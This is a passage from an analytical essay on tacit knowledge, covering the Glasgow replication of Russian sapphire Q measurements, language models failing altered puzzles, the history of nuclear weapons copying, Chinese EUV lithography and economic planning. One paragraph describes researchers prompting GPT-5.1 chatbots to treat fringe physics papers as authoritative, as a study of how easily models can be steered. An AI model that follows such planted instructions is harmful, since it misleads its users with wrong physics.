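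The discrepancy mattered because physicists were planning new detectors for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space from distant collisions, and their mirrors needed a material with a very high Q. Teams at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow all tried to repeat the Russian result.

To measure Q, an experimenter hangs the crystal from a loop of thread in a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating with an electric field and watches the vibration die away with a laser. The difficulty is that energy also leaks into the thread, the clamp and the remaining air. The losses add up:

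1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(everything else)

If Western crystals were as good as the best Russian ones, a reading of 5×10⁷ meant seven-eighths of the lost energy was escaping through the apparatus. But a poor crystal in a perfect apparatus would give the same reading. A TEA laser either fires or does not, whereas each sapphire run produced a plausible number with no sign of whether the crystal or the apparatus had caused it. The Russians also let people think they might have special crystals, developed for military purposes.

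In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high Q in either place. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging it without getting a Q above about 2×10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned with another in the summer of 1999, and after a 90-hour week they measured a Q above 10⁸. They got a similar result with an American-grown crystal. By September, a member of the group had repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

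### What Glasgow learned from Checkhov

Collins sorts what experimenters pass on by personal contact into five kinds:

- Concealed knowledge is what an experimenter keeps to herself or a journal has no room to print.
- Mismatched salience, which Collins later counted under relational knowledge, arises because the two sides pay attention to different variables.
- Ostensive knowledge is what people can convey by showing or pointing, but not with words, diagrams or photographs.
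- Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that matters although the expert does not realize it. A visitor can copy it without either of them noticing.
- Uncognizable knowledge is what people can do without knowing how, such as speaking their native language grammatically. Others acquire it only by apprenticeship and unconscious imitation.

The table shows what the Glasgow group changed after working with Checkhov and how Collins classifies each change.

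| | Glasgow's practice before | Checkhov's practice | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Pumped for about 2.5 hours before each run | Pumped for half as long and saved the best vacuum for final runs | Concealed or mismatched salience |
| Length of thread | About as long as in a full-sized detector | As short as possible | Concealed or mismatched salience |
| Clamp | Did not know how much adjustment it might need | Made many tiny adjustments | Ostensive |
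| Thread | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk, with polished tungsten for final runs | Mismatched salience, ostensive, unrecognised |
| Grease on the thread | Apiezon, a laboratory grease | Lard, or grease from his own skin | Mismatched salience, ostensive, unrecognised |
| Patience | Tended to accept a reading that repeated all morning | Went on varying the set-up for days | Not classified |

A short thread helps because its resonances are farther apart. They are spaced at intervals of v/2ℓ, where v is the speed of a wave along the stretched thread and ℓ is its length. If one of them falls near the frequency of the crystal, the thread drains energy from it. Halving the length doubles the spacing, which makes a match less likely. The Glasgow physicists certainly knew this formula, and a published Moscow diagram showed a short thread, but a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic.

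Checkhov knew that a poorer vacuum was good enough to show which set-ups were promising, so he could pump for less time before each exploratory run and do more trials. In 90 hours, a team that pumps for 2.5 hours before each run can pump down at most 36 times, and a team that pumps for half as long can do so at most 72 times. Pumping time makes up most of τ in the learning-time formula, and Checkhov halved it for these runs.

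The grease was harder to explain. Too much made the thread wobble, and too little made it stick and slip. One method was to hang the crystal in a thicker thread wiped with lard, which left a thin ring of grease, then re-hang it on fine silk in the same place. The other was to draw the silk across the bridge of the nose or behind the ear. Only some people had suitable skin, so the Glasgow notebooks recorded whose grease was on each thread. A physicist who had learned the method told Collins he could judge the ring by eye, and that there was "a feel for what's enough and what's too much".

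The Western researchers learned a set of small practices and how long to persist with them. Nature's 2014 editorial *A little knowledge* instead treats grease from a researcher's nose as the whole explanation. In its account, the Western researchers struggled with lubricants for years before they realized that a Russian was running the thread along his nose. But the Moscow team's book had already recommended a fatty film such as pork fat, and Collins reports that Checkhov used lard and skin grease interchangeably.

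Collins does not think that any uncognizable knowledge passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because the two groups already shared the general language of science. So someone could in principle have told or shown Glasgow nearly everything it needed. The advice to use short threads, silk and less pumping could have been sent by email. Words could not describe the right amount of grease, but a film of the procedure might have helped. The *Journal of Visualized Experiments*, which Nature mentions, asks scientists to record their techniques for this reason. A sensitive enough balance could perhaps have measured the grease.

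### Trust, and how long it really took

Collins claims only that missing tacit knowledge caused some of the twenty-year delay. The Cold War also kept the laboratories apart, and Western physicists had no pressing reason to measure sapphire until they needed it for detectors. The Glasgow group took about a year from the first visit to reproduce the measurement, and spent three weeks working alongside the Russians. It also lost three weeks to a mediocre crystal because of an error about a single object. That was a failure of local knowledge, since the correct value was in a notebook in Moscow.

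The group never saw a high reading during that year but did not doubt the Russian claim. The head of the Glasgow team told Collins that a few days at the apparatus had convinced him, because when Checkhov said a change would make things worse, it did. Collins argues that trust matters because it determines how long people keep trying. He quotes a physicist on helium-neon lasers, which take so much patience to build that a newcomer might conclude they cannot work: "Once you know it will go you can do it."

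Knowing that something is possible therefore saves the trials a reasoner would otherwise run to decide whether to continue. The saving can be large, because the best response to a hundred failures depends on whether another attempt could succeed. A published paper can supply this information in a single line, provided that the reader believes it.

There is also evidence that a group could succeed without a visit. Collins reports that an Australian group briefly mentioned an independent replication in July 1999, a month after Glasgow's success, using a tungsten wire. He adds that an American group seems to have measured a high Q in glass by a different method. The Australian result is the strongest evidence against reading his study as showing that a visit was necessary. If the replication was truly independent, the skill saved trials but a determined group could do without it. How many extra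 trials the Australians needed is unclear, because Collins does not say how long they worked.

He does propose that future papers supply that figure by stating how many runs and how many months the first success took, and how many runs a new sample still needs. He invented the example entry in his paper to illustrate the format. If journals adopted this format, they would publish n and τ from the learning-time formula.

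### How a difficult procedure becomes routine

Collins describes four ways a procedure that once required tacit knowledge stops being difficult. Colleagues who work together find out what the others had not thought to mention, as Glasgow did with the vacuum. Scientists come to understand what used to be only a habit and can then write it down, as when builders of the TEA laser eventually began to discuss the capacitor's position in terms of inductance. Habits that nobody understands can spread from person to person until the whole community has them. Finally, someone can build the skill into a product. By the time Collins wrote his 1974 paper, two Canadian firms were manufacturing the TEA laser, and one British laboratory had bought one after failing to build its own.

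Until a field has explained a habit or built it into a product, newcomers depend on people who already have it, and those people may be too busy to teach. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that requests for talks and visits had stopped his development work for a year.

Collins and Thorne argue that this early period never ends for science as a whole. Relational knowledge becomes explicit, but scientists at the frontier keep producing more of it, and at first it exists only in conversation. A field's newest knowledge is therefore always tacit, even when the field appears to be moving toward writing everything down. Collins and Thorne expect language models to lag at the frontier unless the models get access to those conversations.

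### What the physicists had heard

Collins and Thorne's main example is a group of gravitational-wave physicists who ignored a competent-looking paper because they recognised it as fringe work. Collins and Thorne attribute part of this judgement to the physicists' training. Doctoral students learn to take for granted that a very sensitive detector should send its light through a vacuum, so a paper that disputes this looks odd before anyone has checked an equation. The physicists knew that this habit was risky, and one said he was aware he might be missing an unknown Einstein.

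Physicists sometimes take strange claims seriously. When Joseph Weber said that his metal-bar detectors were far more sensitive than anyone believed, other physicists considered the claim because he had earned their respect. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might find similar criteria in written sources, such as by learning which journals mainstream physicists cite. But they object that a purely statistical test of what is normal would rule out every new idea, including the good ones.

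That is a fair objection to a crude filter, but a model need not reject whatever is rare. It can also read the argument and check the equations, which the physicists Collins questioned had no time to do. A reader who can work through a thousand fringe papers overnight has less need of their skill in choosing what to read. But the model cannot learn this way who the community thinks deserves a hearing, and it would need to know that to predict what physicists will accept or to persuade them.

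### A goat after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also used the Monty Hall problem to test whether models understand a situation that nobody has written about. In the problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, which hide a car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins the car two times in three. In 2023, the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still advised switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions answered correctly.

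Collins and Thorne think that the later versions had absorbed discussion of Fraser's example, or that engineers had inserted the answer by hand. To check, they wrote a puzzle that was not yet on the internet. In it, the few survivors of an apocalypse play the game with the same car and goats, and the question is whether the contestant should change boxes. A survivor might well prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. In that case she should keep her first box, which holds a goat two times in three.

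In late April 2025, they put the question to 20 language models, and all 20 advised switching. A few mentioned the apocalypse, but only to say that it made no difference. The researchers then explained the original puzzle and its solution to people and asked them the question. They received 14 replies and dropped four, two that gave no reasons and two that disputed the original solution. All ten remaining replies raised the possibility that the contestant would want the goat.

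The difference is large, and dropping the four replies does not explain it, because ten out of 14 is still far from none out of 20. But the people had just heard the standard solution, so they could guess that the researchers were asking about whatever had changed, whereas the models received the question on its own. Six of the 20 models were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Google's Gemini, so the panel was less varied than its size suggests. The question also does not rule out wanting the car, in which case "switch" is the right answer.

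The paper supports its result better than its explanation. Collins and Thorne predict that models will pass the apocalypse test within a year or two of publication, because people will have written about it by then. But models that had become better at reasoning would pass it too, so a pass would not show which explanation is right. ChatGPT's success on another version of the puzzle is also awkward for their explanation. Collins invented this version, in which the doors are opaque but the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. He and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle". Its success would be easier to explain if it had learned something general about clues to where the car is.

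### Knowledge that models have and do not use

Researchers have since found the same kind of error with other questions. A popular example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to an online post reporting that four chatbots all recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on six wordings of the question, and six favoured walking every time. Across these and two similar scenarios, those six got 9 of 108 answers right. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, got 16 of 18. When the researchers hid the distance, every model moved towards driving, so the stated distance seems to have pulled the answers away from the purpose of the trip.

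*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gives good evidence that one of these models had the social knowledge that a car wash needs a car. With a short prompt that imposed a structured way of reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in 100 out of 100 trials. When the researchers put the same instructions inside two longer prompts of the kind that companies use in products, it recommended driving in 0 out of 20 trials with one and 6 out of 20 with the other. Whether the model used its knowledge therefore depended on what else was in the prompt.

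Other tests support Collins and Thorne's claim that familiar text can crowd out the actual question, which they call overshadowing. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared real riddles with questions that sound like riddles but have plain, literal answers. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the imitations, and the models that could recite more of the riddles nearly word for word did better on the real ones. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) changed the Monty Hall problem so that switching was wrong, and several models still recommended switching. The models that did not reason step by step before answering performed worst across the altered puzzles. This result favours the view that better reasoning helps, since the models had no new human discussion to draw on.

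Newcomers to a field run the risk that a model will treat an unusual case as the usual one, and experts in a new field meet unusual cases all the time. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) tested this in physics in *Large language models eroding science understanding*. They asked a panel of models to write up a supposed discovery by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of ten. Only one or two of the models noticed that a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none noticed that LIGO could not have detected the pair.

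Neither fact is known only inside laboratories. The frequency of the waves just before two such objects merge is roughly 4,400 hertz divided by their total mass in solar masses, which gives about 4 hertz here. LIGO cannot usefully detect anything much below 10 hertz. A physics student with a textbook could do this calculation, so the models probably failed because they followed the prompt's instruction to write a paper without questioning its premise. Collins, who wrote the prompt, is not a physicist. He learned enough to devise the flawed premise during 45 years among people who detect gravitational waves, which is some evidence that long contact with a field teaches a person what to be suspicious of.

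The same team built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, gave each ten fringe papers, and told them to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. On four questions about the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism, two experts gave the ordinary model between 6 and 10 out of 10 and the altered one 0 or 1. This shows how easily someone can mislead a model's users. It is little evidence about whether a model can recognise fringe work, because the team told the altered model not to try, and the ordinary model's answers agreed with mainstream physics.

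### Letting a model listen

Collins and Thorne accept that a model could learn from expert conversation, and they can imagine one joining a community of physicists and picking up their understanding as Collins did. They think both the model and Collins would still lack something, because neither has been through a general apprenticeship in physics before joining the specialists. People learn from talk in a particular order, first in a family, then in a school and a discipline, and Collins and Thorne think a model would need some similar structure. They also worry that a model fed unlimited speech would lack the boundaries that keep poor ideas out of expert groups.

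Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, had already allowed that models might acquire an equivalent of early socialisation if they learned to understand speech and recognise objects well enough. Others think that models may already hold some tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that some features of the models' architecture satisfy the philosopher Martin Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge, although Davies denied that neural networks could have it. By tacit knowledge she means unstated rules inside a single system, which is compatible with Collins's view that some knowledge belongs to a community. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, a speculative paper about computer memory, agree with Collins that some knowledge is communal.

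*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a measurement. The researchers had one model label texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw only the labelled texts and tried to write the instruction that would have produced the labels. The researchers then compared the labels that the original and reconstructed instructions produced on new texts. They tested about 1,200 concepts with models of increasing size, and extrapolated to estimate which concepts even very large models would fail to pass on.

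Models can already convey concepts that depend on a local pattern to each other well. Future models may also be able to convey concepts about a whole text, such as whether a story's invented world is consistent. The concepts that seemed to reach a ceiling, such as "comic voice", were tied to identity and awareness of social groups, and showing the second model examples did little to help. People agreed moderately or strongly on 76% of the concepts that the models struggled with. Collins would expect roughly these concepts to be difficult, though he was writing about what a community knows, and the experiment measures what one model can convey to another.

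The ceiling is an extrapolation, and Spangher and colleagues stress that it depends on the models involved. It may also matter less to an AI company than to a teacher, since the company can copy a model that has learned the concept, though the first model would still have to learn it somewhere. A laboratory could test such learning directly by letting a model follow its meetings for a year, then asking it which new papers the physicists will choose to read, and comparing its answers with those of a model that had seen only the journals.

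## Copying nuclear weapons and fighter aircraft

A physicist who wanted to build a TEA laser could usually learn what the papers left out by visiting someone who had one. A state that wants to copy a nuclear weapon or a stealth fighter needs thousands of people with different skills, as well as materials, factories and money, and it can seldom visit the people who have already built one. States have tried anyway, sometimes using a rival's plans. The histories of these attempts show how long they took, but it is much harder to work out how much of that time was spent acquiring skill.

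### Forty-three people, then three thousand

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that written knowledge is not enough to make a nuclear weapon. They thought that if nobody practised the necessary skills for long enough, the weapon would in an important sense be uninvented, and a state that wanted it back would have to repeat much of the original work.

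The two sociologists begin with the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs. Many physicists expected its job to be simple once factories had produced the nuclear material. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his friend Edward Teller not to bother joining. The first plan for the laboratory, from 1942, called for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the study, part of the growth came from extra work the laboratory took on, but much of it came from practical engineering problems that the physicists had assumed would be easy.

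Some of the best reasoners of their time, working from sound theory, underestimated the size of the task by a factor of dozens. They still finished it in about three years, although none of them had built a bomb before.

### What the designers could not write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories about unclassified matters. Designers there relied on large computer programs that simulate an explosion. These programs use well-established physics but leave some of it out, and the designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured force came within 25% of it. They compensated with what they called judgement, which included a sense of which results to trust. One designer tried and failed to put all of this into a classified textbook, saying "It's too dynamic."

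The interviewees estimated that a new designer with a suitable physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

These are rare direct figures for how long an able newcomer takes to learn the skill, even when working alongside experts. They may reflect the shortage of feedback more than the difficulty of the skill. Designers learned a great deal from full nuclear tests, but these were expensive and politically sensitive. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty got a place on the test schedule. In the learning-time formula, k was tiny, so faster thinking would have saved a newcomer little time.

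The interviewees also had a motive to stress judgement, since governments were considering a ban on testing and many designers opposed it. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have preferred to say that their programs were enough. They more readily accept that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons, so their experience may not apply to simpler ones.

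During a voluntary pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 and lasted about three years, some senior staff left the laboratories, and those who stayed grew more confident in their simulations. "Young folks really believe them if the old timers have left," one interviewee recalled. When testing resumed, the results showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on many weapons. The laboratories had found it hard to notice their loss of skill because they had no test results to contradict the simulations.

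### Copies that took longer than the original

If written plans were enough, a state that had them should have taken less time than the Americans to build a bomb. The table gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates for the five best-documented national programmes.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Close contact with an earlier team | Began by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
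| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |

Soviet designers worked from a detailed description of the American atomic bomb that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to them from Los Alamos. Officials questioned why their leader, Yuli Khariton, needed the 70 people he asked for, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later said that his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. The documents still saved some work because they made the team confident enough to pursue fewer approaches at once.

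Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs until his arrest, and they wrote a manual from memory. They could list the parts and explain the principle, but they had not been involved in every aspect of the work and often did not know how to make what they described. The first plan for a British research establishment, covering reactors as well as weapons, allowed for fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people in non-industrial jobs, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The British had set out to copy the American bomb but changed the design, partly for safety.

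The table is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than it first looks. Britain was the only country with close personal contact, yet it took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents. The obvious explanation is that Stalin gave his programme top priority, while parts of the British government refused to release skilled staff. Each country also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that nobody can tell how long design alone would have taken.

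The Soviet programme designed its bomb while it built the factories, so a lack of skill would have delayed the bomb only if the skill took longer to acquire than the factories took to build. Missing tacit knowledge might therefore have added a great deal of labour but very little delay. The histories give much better evidence for the added labour than for any delay.

### Programmes that had the materials

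A few cases come closer to isolating the effect of skill. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in September 1952 with money, access to the national stock of nuclear material and permission to read Los Alamos's documents. But its relations with Los Alamos were poor, and few of its staff had designed a weapon. Its first two tests failed in 1953, and it had no success until March 1955.

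In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for an American intelligence journal, Dennis (2013) presents Livermore's early failures as an example of how hard it is for competent people to build a nuclear weapon when they lack the skill. But he also mentions that Livermore had chosen a design quite unlike the Los Alamos weapons. A team that copied those weapons might have succeeded at once. The first tests of the overseas programmes all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi concede counts against a strong version of their view.

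China reportedly gave Pakistan a proven weapon design and, according to press accounts that Dennis cites, enough material for two bombs in 1982. Dennis thinks the gift hardly sped up the programme. An American official said that a cookbook design "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". If the reports are right, this is the best evidence that a lack of skill caused delay by itself, but it comes from unnamed officials and concerns secret events.

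From the 1970s, Iraq bought a great deal of equipment from Western companies, collected the open literature and obtained relevant software, but by 1991 it still had no nuclear weapon. International inspectors who examined the programme after the Gulf War found that a lack of skilled people had held it back. An Israeli air raid had also destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and the war ended the programme, so it is unclear how much longer Iraq would have needed.

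Knowing that a nuclear weapon could be built helped nearly every country that tried to build one. France began serious work after Britain's success showed that a country did not have to be a superpower to build a bomb. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, while the Soviet Union, Britain and China each took five years or less. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge matters more for a country's first weapon than for later ones. They also suggest that experience in civilian nuclear power can supply some of the skill, and they cannot rule out an easier route to a crude weapon.

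Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme but makes it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. The historical record fits this conclusion, though neither he nor MacKenzie and Spinardi can quantify the delay.

### Fogbank

MacKenzie and Spinardi expected the skill to fade if nobody used it for perhaps two generations. The American laboratories had the same worry, and the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that scientists were recording weapons know-how in an archive called the Knowledge Preservation Project. The know-how for one material had already been lost.

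Fogbank is the code name of a material whose composition remains secret. According to *Chasing Fogbank* (Desmond, 2016), the United States used it in the W76, a submarine missile warhead manufactured between 1978 and 1987. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the arsenal, began a programme to extend the warhead's life and found that it could no longer make the material. The factory had closed, the records were incomplete, and most of the people who had made Fogbank had retired or left.

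The agency knew this was a risk. According to the audit office of the US Congress, it planned to build a new plant early, practise in a small pilot plant and develop a substitute, but it did not carry out the plan properly. Wes O'Donnell, a writer on military affairs, says engineers thought they had a working process in 2007, but the product failed its tests. That September the agency made Fogbank its top priority, and in 2008 it succeeded in making it. The audit office's report, GAO (2009), put the cost overrun at $69 million and the delay at a year or more. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008.

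Los Alamos explained the failure in a 2009 article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. The original material had contained an essential impurity, which modern purification removed. Nobody in the 1980s had known that the impurity mattered.

Even a complete record of what the original makers knew would therefore have left out the important fact. Interviewing them all would have helped only if one of them had happened to mention where the ingredients came from. The gap resembles the short lead in the laser, except that the new team was trying to copy its own organisation's work. Good reasoning could still close the gap once the product had failed, because chemists could compare old material with new and look for the difference. This seems to have taken them about a year.

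Arms control groups blame management more than lost knowledge. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concludes from the audit that poor planning did at least as much damage as the loss of trained staff. The Arms Control Association lists an unrealistic timetable, disagreements over safety procedures and weak oversight. Both groups were arguing against people who used Fogbank as a reason to design new warheads, so neither side was neutral. But the audit supports them, since an agency that had practised in its pilot plant would have found the impurity problem years earlier, while it still had time to spare.

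The Fogbank case modestly supports the idea of uninvention. After about twenty years without production, the makers had lost some of their ability to produce Fogbank. They recovered that ability at a cost that was small for a nuclear programme, but they had old warheads to examine, surviving records and a rich government. Later work on disarmament, such as Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions.

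### Three physicists and a paper design

The Nth Country Experiment seems to point the other way. In May 1964, the laboratory at Livermore hired physicists who had just finished their doctorates and asked them to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. The experiment tested whether a small country with a few capable people could produce a credible design. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) names three of the physicists and reports that they had little or no experience of nuclear physics. The experiment ended in April 1967, after about three person-years of work.

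The laboratory's summary report is still heavily censored, but its conclusion was that such a country could do it. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment"* (2003) cites interviews in which the participants recalled learning that their device, if built and tested, would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

This is strong evidence of what explicit knowledge can do. Twenty years after the first bomb, able newcomers could produce a plausible design from library sources, without a mentor, in less time than the weapons laboratories needed to train a recruit. The two figures are compatible because the recruits were learning to improve advanced weapons, while the three physicists only had to design one that would work.

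It is much weaker evidence about making a weapon. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in Nuclear Secrecy's *Weekly Document 8* (2012), points out that the three did not build a bomb, and that a paper design is nothing compared with producing the material and the parts. The Soviet, British and Chinese teams had most of their trouble at this stage.

The experiment also depended on experienced weapons designers at Livermore, who told the three physicists that their design was credible. A small country with the same document would have had to test the design or get its own experts to find out whether to believe it. The physicists therefore did without tacit knowledge while designing, but relied on the Livermore designers' tacit knowledge to judge the result.

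A design that looks right to an expert is good evidence that any general reasoner who produced it can read and reason, but poor evidence that they could build it. Researchers who study beginners in biology have also had to distinguish between these abilities.

### A warship in three years, a fighter in twelve

Fighter aircraft show how complexity, rather than secret materials, can make a weapon hard to copy. Scholars of international relations have often assumed that rising powers enjoy an "advantage of backwardness", because they can copy what the leaders invented. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this advantage has shrunk because modern weapons combine so many advanced parts that the hard step is making them work together. Much of the knowledge of how to do that lies in the experience of firms and their staff, so it is missing from stolen files.

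Andrea and Mauro Gilli compare two attempts to match a rival's weapons. Before the First World War, Germany tried to match the British navy. HMS Dreadnought, the battleship that made older ones obsolete, entered service in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in 1909. China had much more help from espionage and open global markets when it tried to match American stealth fighters. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, and in 2018 the Gillis still judged that China was struggling to equal American aircraft. Gady (2019) summarises their view in the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*: the complexity of modern weapons has greatly reduced what spying and reverse engineering can achieve.

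The comparison shows that the delay grew, but not why. Germany in 1906 was already a leading industrial country with first-rate shipyards and gunmakers, while China in the 1990s was poor and had never built a first-class jet engine. The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019) identifies the complexity of the industrial base that modern weapons require as the core of the argument. That base includes craft skill, but also suppliers, test ranges and decades of spending, and the twelve-year delay reflects all of these together.

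In *Correspondence*, Horowitz and Pasandideh (2019) responded to the article in the journal that had published it, and the Gillis replied there. Slow imitation of one aircraft does not show that the balance of power is changing slowly, because a country can gain a military advantage without matching its rival's best aircraft, for instance by building more aircraft or better missiles.

Later events suggest that China was only delayed. It showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, in November 2024, and photographs of two new tailless prototypes appeared that December. It now probably has more J-20s than the United States has F-22s, which went out of production in 2011. In March 2025 the United States chose Boeing to build a successor, the F-47. It is still unclear in 2026 whether China's stealth fighters match American ones in quality, because key measurements, such as visibility to radar,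 are secret and the aircraft have not met in combat.

### Engineers who changed employers

Skill can spread much faster when the people who have it move. Dennis gives an early example from the 1930s, when laboratories struggled to build cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles, from the many papers published by the inventor's group at Berkeley. Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists in America, hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure that his cyclotron would work.

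China appears to have done the same on a far larger scale. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the circuits of the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Each costs about $250 million, and ASML has never sold one to China. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team had completed a prototype in early 2025. Daily Sabah's version of the report, citing two people with knowledge of the project, says former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) adds that they worked under false names and used parts from older ASML machines.

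The prototype could generate the right light but had not produced working chips. The official target for working chips is 2028, according to Asia Times, though the sources thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial use in 2019, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*. If China meets either date, it will have covered the same stage in three to five years.

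That would save a lot of time, but not all of it because of the engineers. ASML had to find out whether the technology could work commercially and wait for suppliers to invent parts. The Chinese team knows that it works, has old machines to take apart, and is part of an effort with thousands of engineers and a great deal of state money. In 2026, Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reported progress on an older type of machine but said the EUV system was still years from production.

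The main technical obstacle Reuters described was the precision optics. ASML buys these from the German company Zeiss, so engineers who leave ASML can explain what the mirrors must do, but not necessarily how to make them.

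## Central planning with AI, and a shop run by an AI model

States that copied nuclear weapons and fighter aircraft needed the skills of a few thousand people, but a government planning a whole economy would need facts scattered among nearly everyone in it. Economists argued for much of the twentieth century about whether such planning could work, and some think AI has reopened the question.

### The argument over planning

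Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, summarise the older dispute, known as the socialist calculation debate. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that if nobody privately owns factories and machines, nobody trades them, so they have no genuine prices. Without prices, a planner cannot tell whether a load of steel would do more good in a railway or a bridge. In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the prices itself and, with enough information, use them and production targets to guide what factories make and what customers buy.

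Hayek objected that the board could never have enough information. Much of what it would need is the local knowledge he described in 1945, which nobody can collect and pass on before it goes out of date. He complained that a theory in which the planner already has all the data "assumes the problem away". He concluded that the person on the spot should make the decisions, and that she can learn what she needs to know about everyone else from market prices. If tin becomes scarce, its users see a higher price and use less, without needing to know which mine has closed.

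### Two cafés and a headquarters

Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Zoë Hitzig of Harvard turn Hayek's argument into a small mathematical model and ask what AI would change. The model has two local managers and a headquarters. In one of their examples, the headquarters runs a café franchise and each manager runs one café. They ask who should own the cafés, because the owner decides what to do in situations the contract does not cover.

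The parties first agree who owns what. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as a manager learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally they earn money and divide it based on what each could have earned without the others. Everyone does somewhat too little because they keep only part of what their effort produces. The better form of ownership gives people more reason to make that effort.

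The number λ is the gain from directing the cafés together. If λ is 1.5, a manager's extra effort produces 50% more when headquarters directs both cafés than when it works with only hers. The number α is the share of the result in her own café that she could achieve without headquarters. If α is 0.2, her extra effort would produce a fifth as much there as it would with headquarters.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the income by the Shapley value, a rule that averages what each party adds over every order in which the three might join. They assume that the managers cannot work together without headquarters. A manager therefore counts as working alone in half of the orders, as joining headquarters alone in a sixth, and as joining both of the others in a third. The last part is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it drops out of the comparison. If v is what a little extra effort yields when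 she works with headquarters and her own café, the remaining reward for that effort is

- λv/6 if headquarters owns the cafés
- v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns her own

The first is larger when

λ > 1 + 3α

Suppose that α is 0.2 and v is $60. A manager who owns her café expects $10 from working with headquarters and $6 from what she could do alone, or $16 in all. If headquarters owns the café, she loses the $6 because she can no longer fall back on working alone, but the $10 is multiplied by λ. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to try if λ is above 1.6. The threshold is 4 for a manager who could do everything alone (α = 1). It is 1 for a manager who could do nothing alone (α = 0), so any gain from coordination is enough.

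The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can be better even when λ does not meet the condition.

### When the knowledge stays with the manager

To represent Hayek's argument, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give each manager a second asset, her local knowledge, and assume that a café produces nothing without it. They also assume at first that she cannot transfer this knowledge to anyone.

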